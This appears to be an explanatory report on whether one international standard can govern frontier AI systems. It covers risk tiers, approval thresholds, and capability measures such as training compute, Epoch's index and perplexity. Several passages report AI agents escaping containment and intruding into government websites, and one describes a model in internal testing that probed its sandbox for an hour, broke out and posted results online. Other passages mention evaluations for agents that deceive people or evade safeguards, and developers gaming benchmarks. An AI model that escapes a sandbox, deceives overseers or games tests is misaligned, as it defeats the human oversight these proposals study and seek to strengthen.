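# Can one international standard govern AI systems that differ in capability and purpose?

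## What is an international reference standard for AI, and what does the proposal ask for?

An international reference standard for artificial intelligence (AI) would be a measure or set of requirements that several countries agree on and no single developer controls. Assessors could use it to judge AI systems from different companies. For the most capable systems, it was still a proposal in late November 2026. Company heads, laboratories and governments had put forward several versions since July. The common idea is to apply one standard to all frontier models, whoever builds them, with stricter criteria and harder approval for the more powerful ones.

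A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability any developer has reached, so which models qualify changes with each round of releases. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the American think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) counted seven in May 2026, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. Five of those companies are American, Mistral is French and DeepSeek is Chinese, which is the simplest reason for wanting an international standard.

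### Benchmarks, standards, thresholds and laws

People use the word "standard" for several different things, which an example can help distinguish. Suppose a laboratory wants to know how well its model can break into computer networks. It could run a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The benchmark might consist of a hundred simulated networks, with one point for each network the model enters. If the model scores 70, nobody is obliged to act on the score, and it may not be comparable with another laboratory's 70 if the other model had more time or better tools.

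A technical standard is a document that settles such matters for everyone who adopts it. It might specify the hundred networks, the hours and the tools, and list the safeguards a developer should put around a model that does well. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a capability, such as refusals, monitoring or limits on access. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which extra requirements begin, such as 60 points out of 100. A law makes requirements compulsory. For example, it could forbid the release of any model that scores above 60 until a regulator has examined its safeguards.

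Existing statutes use a cruder criterion, the amount of computation used to train a model. The threshold is 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in the European Union's AI Act and 10²⁶ in the California and New York laws. Computation is a workable proxy for what a model can do, but a fixed threshold quickly becomes outdated. Citing the research group Epoch AI, Sexton reports that at least 30 models had crossed the European threshold by June 2025 and that 357 may have done so by 2030, when most of them will presumably be far from the frontier. He therefore prefers definitions that are based on capability and that officials can revise. The EU's AI Office already has some power to designate a model based on its capabilities.

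Trade law separates standards from laws more sharply than ordinary speech does. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, whose definitions the American National Standards Institute reprints (ANSI, 2022), defines a standard as a document from a recognised body that gives rules or guidelines for common and repeated use. Compliance with a standard is voluntary, while compliance with a technical regulation is mandatory. Teaching material from the Jean Monnet Program (2025) draws the same distinction. A country can keep out an import that breaks a technical regulation, but a product that doesn't meet a standard may still be sold, though buyers may reject it.

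A voluntary standard becomes binding, even if its text stays the same, when a law, contract or market-access rule requires compliance with it. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues note in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that EU product-safety rules have relied on standards since the 1980s for technical detail, such as what "sufficiently robust" means for a given product. WTO members have also committed to using international standards as far as possible in domestic regulation, so an international AI standard could enter the law of countries that had little part in writing it. A ministry can write the standard into its contracts by buying only from suppliers that meet it. A government can also make compliance a condition of market access. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that frontier models undergo assessment voluntarily at first and later have to pass it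 before deployment in the United States, as ITPro reported in *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*.

Some bodies deliberately stop short of setting formal standards. The British government's AI Security Institute said in October, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), that it wanted to help establish practices that could later inform formal standards and was not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

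### History, 2023 to 2026

Much of the present proposal already appears in a 2023 white paper by Anderljung and colleagues, a group from AI laboratories, universities and policy institutes. They argued that frontier models need their own rules because dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a released model, and capabilities spread quickly to others. For example, when Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted copies on several websites within a week.

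Anderljung and colleagues proposed a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting requirements to show regulators what developers were doing, and ways to secure compliance, ranging from voluntary certification to fines and government licences. They expected that standards might begin as voluntary practice and later become legal requirements, and they thought licences were justified only for the riskiest activities. They were writing mainly with the United States in mind. They also conceded that the field lacked a robust set of evaluations (structured tests of a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards), without which nobody could apply the standards they wanted.

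The international step came a year later, in May 2024, when sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* listed signatories from the United States, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including China's Zhipu.ai. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) had recorded further organisations by February 2025. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to publish the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep the risk below them.

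Each company set its own threshold, which is a weakness for anyone who wants a common standard. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* recorded that 27 nations at the same summit had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds. In September 2026, 22 political leaders called for common standards, but their text specified no technical thresholds either, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out.

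Two developments made the question pressing in 2026. AI capabilities grew faster than several of the practices for managing their risks, according to the AI Security Institute. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools on their own, also got into outside systems without permission. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's review of September, describes containment failures that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed, and intrusions by OpenAI agents into government websites in Australia and the United States.

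### Three meanings of "single"

A single standard for AI could be one measure of capability, so that a score means the same thing wherever an assessor obtains it. It could also be one boundary, a level of capability that nobody may cross without permission. Most ambitiously, it could be one full rulebook, with identical duties everywhere, including on testing, security, incident reports and penalties. Governments would be agreeing to something very different in each case, and the debate becomes confused when a speaker argues for one and a listener thinks they mean another.

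Suppose the developer of the model that scored 70 on the network test works in a country whose government has accepted the common measure. The national testing body runs the same hundred tasks under the same conditions as its foreign counterparts and shares the result. Other countries then propose a boundary at 60, above which a developer must stop until an international body consents. The government refuses because it wants to make that decision itself. It also refuses the common rulebook because its own courts and agencies already deal with incident reports and penalties. It can consistently refuse both and still accept the measure, since a score of 70 means the same thing in every country. Under this arrangement, the other countries get information about the model but have no say over what happens to it.

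Something close to this happened in 2026. The United States belongs to a network of government institutes that completed its first guidance on good evaluation practice in July, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). In September, the United States did not sign the leaders' call. The parallel is loose because the network produced shared guidance rather than a shared measure, and not signing a non-binding text falls short of a formal refusal. Japan's position was more explicit. After an international meeting in November, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi argued for more exchange between countries on risk assessment but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, as Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reported.

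OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September 2026, also treats common measurements and a mechanism for complementary national and international standards as separate tasks.

### The four parts of the proposal

The fullest form of the proposal starts with a common measure that places models from different developers on one scale. Proposed measures range from sets of benchmarks to a single statistic. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* argued for comparing developers by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next fragment of text.

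The proposal sets a boundary somewhere on that scale that developers may not cross on their own authority. The boundary need not be permanent. In the same post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested limits that would hold until researchers' ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone, according to Mint's *Explained*.

Requirements also become stricter as systems become more capable, usually through a scale of risk tiers, each with its own rules. A modest model might need only basic documentation, while a very capable one might need outside testing, strong security against theft and continuous monitoring. Anderljung and colleagues described a similar scale for release decisions, which could range from deployment without restriction, through deployment with safeguards, to no deployment.

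The remaining part is an approval threshold, which is the evidence and consent a developer needs before it may train a system further or release it. Most people picture this as a check before release, as with a new medicine, but Anderljung and colleagues also saw reasons to consider an earlier check. Thieves can take a model before its release, companies use unreleased models internally, and some models may never go on general sale. They compared such models to experimental aircraft, which in the United States need a special certificate even for test flights. The argument is stronger now than it was in 2023, because agents escaped from test environments in 2026, and a licence that covers only release does not cover a model still being tested.

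Some of the four parts depend on others, but no two depend on each other. A boundary needs some measure to locate it, and an approval step needs requirements for the approver to check. A common measure needs none of the other parts, so it is the easiest to accept alone. Countries could adopt all four parts and still keep their own laws on copyright, privacy and liability.

### Capability and intended purpose

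Any such standard has to deal with systems that differ in capability and intended purpose. Capability is what a system can do when testers draw out its full abilities, whatever the provider sells it for. Intended purpose is the use the provider offers it for, such as medical triage or writing code.

Capability and purpose can vary independently. A hospital's triage assistant and a programmer's coding assistant may run on the same frontier model, so they share the same underlying capability but have very different purposes. Two triage assistants may share a purpose while one runs on a frontier model and the other is a small program that can only sort patients by urgency.

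A system's purpose can be a poor guide to its danger. Anderljung and colleagues cite a case in which researchers set a narrow drug-discovery system to find the most toxic molecules it could. It identified over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. An assessor who had considered only the system's purpose would have missed this danger. Capability is also an incomplete guide, because the same ability can be harmless or harmful depending on who uses it. A model that writes persuasive text is as useful to a propagandist as to a company drafting internal messages, and the developer often cannot foresee which of them will use it.

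The drug-discovery system also shows a limit of the proposal, which is that a standard for all frontier models would not cover all dangerous AI. Anderljung and colleagues excluded narrow models, even dangerous ones, from their definition of frontier AI because they thought more targeted laws would suit such models better.

The drafters of the standard also have to decide whether it applies to models or to systems. A model is the trained core, and a system is the finished product around it, with its tools, permissions and instructions. Sexton points out that agent products such as OpenAI's Codex are systems, that rules written for models will not cover them, and that they carry different risks from the models inside them.

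## How would requirements rise with a system's power?

In a graded scheme, a system's risk tier determines what its developer has to do. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025) defines the tiers as categories of expected harm, with the safeguards and responses for each set in advance. Developers can then budget for the requirements, and regulators don't have to devise them when a model is already finished and ready for release.

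### From classification to decision

Suppose a scheme sorts models into three tiers by how many of 100 simulated networks they break into, with boundaries at 30 and 60. An assessor tests the model from the earlier example, which broke into 70, and puts it in the top tier. The published rules for that tier require strong security against theft, monitoring of users, and refusals that hold up when someone tries to get round them. To show that it meets these rules, the developer might submit a security audit and the results of a trial in which outside experts spent two weeks trying to make the model attack a network. A body with authority over the release reviews this evidence and approves the model, refuses it, or attaches conditions, such as allowing only vetted security firms to use it for the first three months.

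Classification is harder than this example suggests, because the tiers are based on harm while the test measures ability, so somebody has to estimate how much harm a given ability would cause. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), which convened experts to work on a common set of tiers, favours numerical estimates where possible, as in nuclear safety and aviation, and systematic qualitative modelling elsewhere. For instance, a model that raises the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack by one in a thousand adds $10 million a year in expected harm. That change in probability is hard to estimate, since a new kind of model has no accident record.

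The evidence can also be weak. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for laws that require audited risk assessments. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the idea but asks who would audit the reports and who would decide whether they were good enough. He doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game. He notes, as an example, that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with a California law and keeps a separate policy of its own.

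Governments have already blocked AI models and set conditions on their release without any tiers to guide them. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that an American export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight in June 2026. The company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no established rules to follow. Hoping to avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted partners at launch. It released the model to the public in July, after negotiations and testing with the Commerce Department. Under a graded scheme, both companies would have known the requirements before they finished their models.

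### Two ways to raise an approval threshold

When people say that more powerful systems should face a "higher approval threshold", they may mean stronger evidence or consent from a higher authority. In a bank, for example, a branch manager can approve a small loan based on pay slips. For a large loan, the bank may ask for stronger evidence, such as audited accounts, send the decision to a higher authority, such as head office, or do both.

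For AI, the evidence required could range from a developer's own test results, through outside testing and a numerical limit on risk, to a mathematical proof. Approval could come from the developer's own board, a national regulator or an international body. Stronger evidence takes developers more time and money to produce, and sometimes nobody knows how to produce it. If an international body must consent, governments give up some of their control.

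### The Future of Life Institute's tiers

In February 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools*, which proposes requirements that rise with a system's power. An assessor asks whether the system is strong in autonomy, in generality and in intelligence, and counts the yes answers.

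A system is strong in autonomy if it can carry out multi-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight. Self-driving cars and trading bots qualify, but GPT-4 does not. Strong generality means a wide scope, competence at tasks the system was not specifically trained for, and a significant ability to learn new ones. GPT-4 has it, but image generators and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, do not. Strong intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best or, for a general model, across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold and OpenAI's o3 model qualify, but GPT-4 does not.

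| Tier | What puts a system there | Requirements for training | Requirements for deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT0 | Weak in all three properties | None | None |
| RT1 | Strong in one | None | National authorities audit the system's safety wherever people can use it, including by attacking it with and without access to its inner workings |
| RT2 | Strong in two | The developer registers with its national authority | National authorities wherever people can use the system must approve a company assessment that keeps the risk of major harm below an authorised level |
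| RT3 | Strong in all three | The developer's national authority approves a safety and security plan in advance | National authorities wherever people can use the system must certify a formal proof that it meets its specifications, including on cybersecurity, controllability, resistance to malicious use and a kill switch that nobody can remove |
| RT4 | More than 10²⁷ operations in training, or more than 10²⁰ operations per second in use | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap |

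By this count, AlphaFold is in Tier 1, and so is GPT-3, which could attempt almost anything but did much of it badly. The o3 model, which is general and reasons at an expert level, is in Tier 2. Counting is simple, but it treats the three properties as equally dangerous. The institute also lists MuZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself board games and video games, as both general and intelligent. That would put it in Tier 2 with o3, although a program that plays chess can do far less damage than a model that answers questions about biology at an expert level.

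Each tier requires stronger evidence, starting with an audit, then a numerical estimate of risk, then a proof. The institute models the numerical requirement on nuclear power. An American plant can operate only if government-appointed experts approve a company study that puts the yearly risk of a meltdown below one in a million. National bodies make all decisions up to Tier 3, but lifting the cap in Tier 4 requires an international agreement. Deployment also needs consent from each country where people can use the system, so a government that refuses keeps the system out of its own country only.

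Tier 3 requires proof, among other things, that the system will never resist being turned off. The institute describes neural networks as unverifiable black boxes, and hopes that AI systems will soon write ordinary code that people can verify and use instead. All of today's frontier models are neural networks, so Tier 3 would in practice ban any that was strong in all three properties. The institute may well intend that, since it argues that tools built for specific problems can deliver almost all of AI's benefits.

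A different difficulty with the training requirements is that a company has to register a Tier 2 system, or get its plan approved for a Tier 3 system, before it can know for certain how autonomous or intelligent the system will be. It would have to predict the tier, and if it predicted too low, it would train without permission. Tier 4's cap on computation avoids this problem because developers plan their computation in advance. The cap is ten times the level at which the California and New York laws begin to apply.

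### Hassabis's framework

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026), Demis Hassabis proposes only two categories of model, frontier and everything else. An American standards body, modelled on the industry-funded regulator of Wall Street brokers, would choose a set of benchmarks. A model that reached certain thresholds on them would count as "Frontier-class", wherever its developer was based and whether or not outsiders could download it. All other models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

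Developers of frontier models would share them with the body up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields. It would also check whether AI agents tried to deceive people or get around their safeguards, and whether a model reasoned in words a person could read. It would update the tests regularly, perhaps every quarter at first, and replace those that had become too easy. Developers would initially help design the tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

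Review would change from voluntary to compulsory once the process had proved "effective and robust". Hassabis told Axios he wanted the body running before the end of 2026. He also wrote that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development among the leading laboratories if the situation were serious enough.

The 30 days are a maximum, since Hassabis wrote "up to". A developer could therefore hand over a model a week before its launch and still comply with the plan. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) instead describes the 30 days as a minimum, which would be a much stricter rule.

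Hassabis and the Future of Life Institute also place the burden of proof differently. Under the institute's higher tiers, the company has to show that its system is safe, so a system that nobody understands well stays off the market. Under Hassabis's plan, the body runs the tests, and a model presumably passes if they turn up nothing serious. If the testers run out of time, a model may therefore be released under Hassabis's plan but not under the institute's. Hassabis does not say what would count as a pass, or whether the body could approve a model with conditions.

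Kahn reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio understood the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary review but wanted a precise plan for making it compulsory, along with independent audits of whether companies met the standards. Hassabis would make review compulsory only after the process has been shown to work, but he sets no date or test for that. Kahn adds that a rule tied to the American market could reach foreign companies that want American customers, but not a government that built a powerful model for its own military.

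The American government had already set up something similar in June, a month before Hassabis's essay, through Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). According to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, it orders officials to develop a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". Developers may then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. Hassabis's plan covers more dangers and has a route to compulsory review. Because the order's process is classified, developers also may not know in advance whether their models meet the threshold.

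### One model under both schemes

Suppose a company plans to build a general-purpose model and sell it as an office assistant. Training will take 4 × 10²⁶ operations, which is below the Future of Life Institute's cap. The model will match human experts in many subjects and work for days with little supervision.

Under the institute's scheme, the assistant is strong in all three properties and belongs in Tier 3. The company's national authority has to approve a safety and security plan before training starts. When the model is ready, the company needs a formal proof that the model is controllable. It can't produce one for a neural network, so the model stays in the laboratory. The company could redesign the assistant to ask a person's permission before every step. If the authorities accepted that this made it weak in autonomy, it would drop to Tier 2, and the company would need a numerical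 risk assessment instead of the proof. But a customer could write a short program that answered yes to every request, and the assistant would be back in Tier 3.

Under Hassabis's plan, a company needs no permission to train a model. Suppose the threshold for "Frontier-class" is 80 points and the finished model scores 84. While review is voluntary, the company can share the model with the standards body or release it without doing so. Once review is compulsory, the model must pass before the company can sell it in the United States. If it fails, the company may still sell it elsewhere and use it internally.

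Now suppose the model scores 78. Hassabis's plan would exempt it, but the institute's scheme would still put it in Tier 3, because the institute compares systems with human experts, while Hassabis's frontier threshold moves as AI advances. The two designs also treat narrow systems differently. The drug-discovery program that proposed 40,000 toxic molecules would probably be in the institute's Tier 1, because it is strong only in intelligence, and would need a safety audit. Hassabis's plan would exempt it because the plan covers only frontier models.

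### The cliff below a threshold

Hassabis's plan would apply all of its requirements to a model that scores 80 points and none to a model that scores 78. The two may be almost equally dangerous, and the difference in their scores could come from chance variation in the test.

Similarly, in 2025 OpenAI said it would not publish a technical safety report for its new GPT-4.1 model because it was "not a frontier model", according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). The company reasoned that its o3 and o4-mini models did better on many benchmarks. From this the public could learn how GPT-4.1 compared with OpenAI's other products, but very little about whether it could do harm.

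A threshold that rises with the frontier makes the problem worse over time. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months, open-source models that no government controls could have the cyber capabilities of mid-2026, along with much more serious biological and nuclear ones. If the threshold keeps rising, those models may fall below it, and in 2028 the standards body would exempt models with an ability it had thought worth testing in 2026. It could prevent this by keeping the thresholds for the most dangerous abilities constant and raising only the others.

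Still, there is a reasonable case for exempting weaker models. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) argues that firms and open-source projects should be free to build models below a significant threshold without licences or audits, and that applying similar standards to them would dilute the attention paid to the most powerful systems. A testing body with limited staff can't examine every model. A sharp cutoff can even do some good if it persuades a developer to leave out a dangerous ability, though it does harm if the developer keeps the ability and trains the model to score just below the cutoff.

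With more tiers, requirements drop less from one tier to the next. In the Future of Life Institute's scheme, a system that loses one of its three properties goes from Tier 3 to Tier 2, where it still needs a risk assessment and official approval. But the drop from a mathematical proof to a numerical estimate is still large, and it can depend on whether human oversight of the system is "significant", a word the institute does not define. Each extra tier also adds a boundary for developers and regulators to argue about.

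### Approval before training or before release

Hassabis's review takes place shortly before release, which would have been too late to prevent an incident that Kahn reported in July 2026. OpenAI was still testing a powerful model internally, in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it off the wider internet. The model had conflicting instructions about where to post the results of an experiment, and one of them named the website GitHub. It spent an hour looking for weaknesses in the sandbox, broke out and posted the results.

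A check before training can examine only the developer's plan and forecast, because there is no model to test yet. Regulators could instead require the developer to stop at set points during training and measure what the model can do so far. They would then have a partly trained model to examine before the developer had spent its whole budget.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed five principles for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), risk assessments would cover training and internal use as well as release, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out compulsory tests. The authorities could block a model's training or deployment if its capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. A developer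 would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a very capable new model to help build the next one.

Unlike an approval, a waiting period ends on a set date whatever anyone has learned in the meantime. No one has to decide whether the model is safe, but the wait doesn't guarantee that the model is any safer at the end. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day waiting period on itself, much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require. It has also moved the start of training for its next advanced model from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protection against theft.

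### OpenAI's evolving limits

OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, was published in November on the same day as Amodei's and also applies to development. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reports that Altman, the company's chief executive, told the UN Security Council in September that nobody should train an AI system without a strong case that it would remain under human control. In the November essay, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set out two principles.

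Altman and Brockman's first principle is to limit how far superintelligence (AI much more capable than people) may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques increased and as people became more capable. They would apply even to a perfectly aligned AI (one that wants exactly what its makers intended), because something far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. The essay leaves open whether "people" includes people who work with AI tools. If it does, every improvement in the tools would raise the limit on the tools themselves.

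The second principle is a series of approval steps, in which a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before going beyond each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman propose setting the thresholds mainly by perplexity, the text-prediction score, alongside other evaluations. The criteria for passing the first threshold would concern monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing. Jakub Pachocki wrote in an earlier post for OpenAI that these criteria might be met by, for example, a successor to the current method of reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

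Both principles allow a model to go further once conditions improve. Some American lawmakers want a permanent limit, which no evidence would be strong enough to lift. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI.

The main objection to the essay is how much it leaves out. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the essay does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories complied, or what would happen if one did not. Altman called the proposal a high-level idea and said the details "will matter a lot" (post reproduced in NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). In 2023, OpenAI was more specific about enforcement when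 it suggested an international authority, similar to the one for nuclear energy, that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment.

The lack of a number is easier to excuse. Developers measure perplexity on different collections of text, so a figure from OpenAI would mean little to its competitors until they had agreed on a common test. The lack of an enforcer is more serious, partly because Altman and Brockman accept that applying the standards will require some judgement but name nobody to exercise it. They argue for shared standards so that careful laboratories do not fall behind careless ones, and they say that OpenAI's pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". If nobody enforced the limit, a laboratory that kept to it could suffer the same disadvantage while a competitor exceeded it.

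## Can different systems be measured on one scale?

A limit like the one OpenAI proposes needs a number that means the same thing for every developer. The main candidates are the computation used in training, a combined score from many benchmarks, and perplexity, which Altman and Brockman chose in their essay of 30 November 2026. A developer can estimate the computation before training starts and measure perplexity during training, but can't run most benchmarks until the model is more or less finished.

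### Training computation

Regulators can apply the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations or the Californian one of 10²⁶ without agreeing on test questions, because they can estimate the total from the size of the model and the amount of text it was trained on. The usual approximation is six operations per token (a word or a piece of one) for each active parameter (an adjustable number in use inside the model). *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), by the AI company Magic, applies this formula to the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. About 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens give 9.67 × 10²⁴ operations, which is 3% below the European threshold. The formula leaves out some of the computation, as Magic acknowledges, so the true total could be above the European threshold.

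A bigger problem is that the amount of computation doesn't show how efficiently a developer used it. Magic claims that its base model, which has had only initial training on text, predicts unfamiliar code as well as DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about a fiftieth of the computation. Magic's largest run used 1.63 × 10²⁴ operations, about a sixth of the European threshold and less than 2% of the Californian one. The company says the resulting model predicted text better than every base model available for download. Magic is describing its own product and put the tests together itself. But even if the true saving were only tenfold, a developer could match a model at the European threshold with 10²⁴ operations and stay exempt.

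If regulators lowered the thresholds as methods improved, they would catch many weak models from inefficient developers. They would also have to guess how efficient the best developers had become, which those developers have good reason to keep secret. A researcher at the testing organisation METR, who posts as Tenobrus, prefers perplexity to computation alone for a similar reason. In a comment that thezvi reproduces, Tenobrus wrote that much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computation more efficiently.

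### Combining benchmarks into one score

Benchmarks come closer to measuring what a model can do, but each one is useful for only a few years. An early model would score near zero on most of today's tests, and a current model gets nearly full marks on the old ones, so no single test measures both well.

An old AI model and a new one may have no useful test in common. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) compares them by linking many tests. Models from the years between were tested on some of the old tests and some of the new, and their results show how much harder the new tests are. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which resembles one that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams.

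The index assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows a simple formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares ARC-AGI and WeirdML, which both have a difficulty of 145.4 but have slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. A model with a capability of 140 should score 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML, and one with a capability of 150 should score 72% and 59%. ARC-AGI therefore separates models more sharply near that difficulty, while WeirdML separates them over a wider range. Epoch estimates every C, D and α together from the published scores, and gives each model a range of plausible values as well as an average.

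The scale has no natural zero or maximum. Epoch AI fixed it by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Epoch's *FAQ* compares the index to an IQ test and says that a single value has meaning only in comparison with others. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate.

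The index was built for research, and regulators would face several problems using it as a threshold. Epoch AI recalculates all scores together whenever new results arrive, so a model's score can change even if nobody has retested it. A law that set a threshold at 155 would have to specify which edition of the index it uses. Developers can also train models to do well on particular benchmarks, or publish only their best results. Epoch AI reduces the effect of selective publication by running some tests itself and collecting other results from independent leaderboards, but it acknowledges that training for benchmarks can inflate a model's score.

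An international standard would have to specify the tests as well as the formula, because two organisations can use the same formula and end up with different scales. Anthropic, for example, adapted Epoch's code for an internal index that covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. According to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*, scores from the internal and public tests cannot be compared directly because too few results connect the two sets of tests.

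### What perplexity measures

A language model begins as a program for predicting text. At each point it gives a probability to every token that could come next. Log-perplexity is minus the average logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that did come next:

log-perplexity = −(1/n) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, the natural logarithms of those probabilities are −0.69, −0.22 and −1.61. The model's log-perplexity is the negative of their average, 0.84. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a log-perplexity of zero. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity. In this example it is 2.3, so the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.3 equally likely tokens. Developers measure perplexity on text they kept out of training.

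Jakub Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (OpenAI, 22 November 2026) reported that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's more recent models score below 0.8. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the right token (strictly, the geometric mean) rose from 37% with GPT-3.5 to 40% with GPT-4, and to more than 45% with the more recent models.

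Those steps are small compared with the changes in what the models could do. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could reason usefully in written steps. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's models acquired "transformative capabilities" in fields such as cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8. The company had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year, and groundbreaking results began when it upgraded to a model that scored about 0.76. Pachocki expects more new capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where the typical probability would be about 50%, but says he does not know what they will be.

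### Pachocki's limit

Pachocki's case for perplexity depends on the claim that pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge collection of text, creates abilities that nobody designed. In his account, later training and prompting mostly draw those abilities out. If he is right, a measure of pretraining tracks the source of new capabilities and should stay useful after today's benchmarks have become too easy.

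Pachocki's limit would be based on perplexity and other measurements, and would hold until monitoring reached an agreed milestone, such as a successor to reading a model's written reasoning. Developers would also agree on how to test the next generation of models, and would try to find flaws in each other's safety arguments by the time anyone first used those models. Pachocki wants this soon because AI could produce a rush of discoveries about pretraining as early as 2027, and he thinks work on alignment and monitoring is unlikely to keep up.

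His post, like Altman and Brockman's later essay, sets no first limit, and PYMNTS notes that it gives no date either. According to a Reuters report relayed in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), the proposal also does not specify the milestone, how to measure it, or who would verify it.

Choosing the limit would be difficult even with goodwill on all sides. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, in a comment that thezvi quotes, that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. Pachocki admits much the same about the past. A limit of 0.72 would therefore mark the edge of what developers have experience with, and nobody could claim that it marks the point where danger starts. It would be a reasonable place to stop and check, but hard to defend against a company that wants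 to go on to 0.71.

### The weaknesses Pachocki concedes

OpenAI's post lists four problems with perplexity as a shared measure. Developers use different test texts and train on different mixtures of data, which makes their scores harder to compare. Perplexity also doesn't correspond to any task that people care about, so a regulator can't tell from a score of 0.76 whether the model can break into a network.

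Perplexity also does not measure progress made outside pretraining. Models that reason at length before they answer are far more capable than models that answer at once, but the reasoning does not improve their perplexity. Pachocki calls this the most notable gap.

The fourth problem is that nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. Text is partly unpredictable, so a score of zero is impossible, and as models approach the true minimum, smaller improvements in the score will correspond to larger gains in intelligence. If the minimum were 0.60, a model at 0.80 would have 0.20 of avoidable error left. Lowering the score to 0.70 would halve that error, and lowering it to only 0.65 would halve it again. Regulators who spaced their limits evenly, at 0.75, 0.70 and 0.65, would allow a bigger jump in ability at each step without knowing it.

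### Tokens, bytes and the choice of text

Log-perplexity is an average over tokens, and developers use different programs, called tokenisers, to divide text into tokens. With a tokeniser that cuts text into longer pieces, the model makes fewer but harder predictions.

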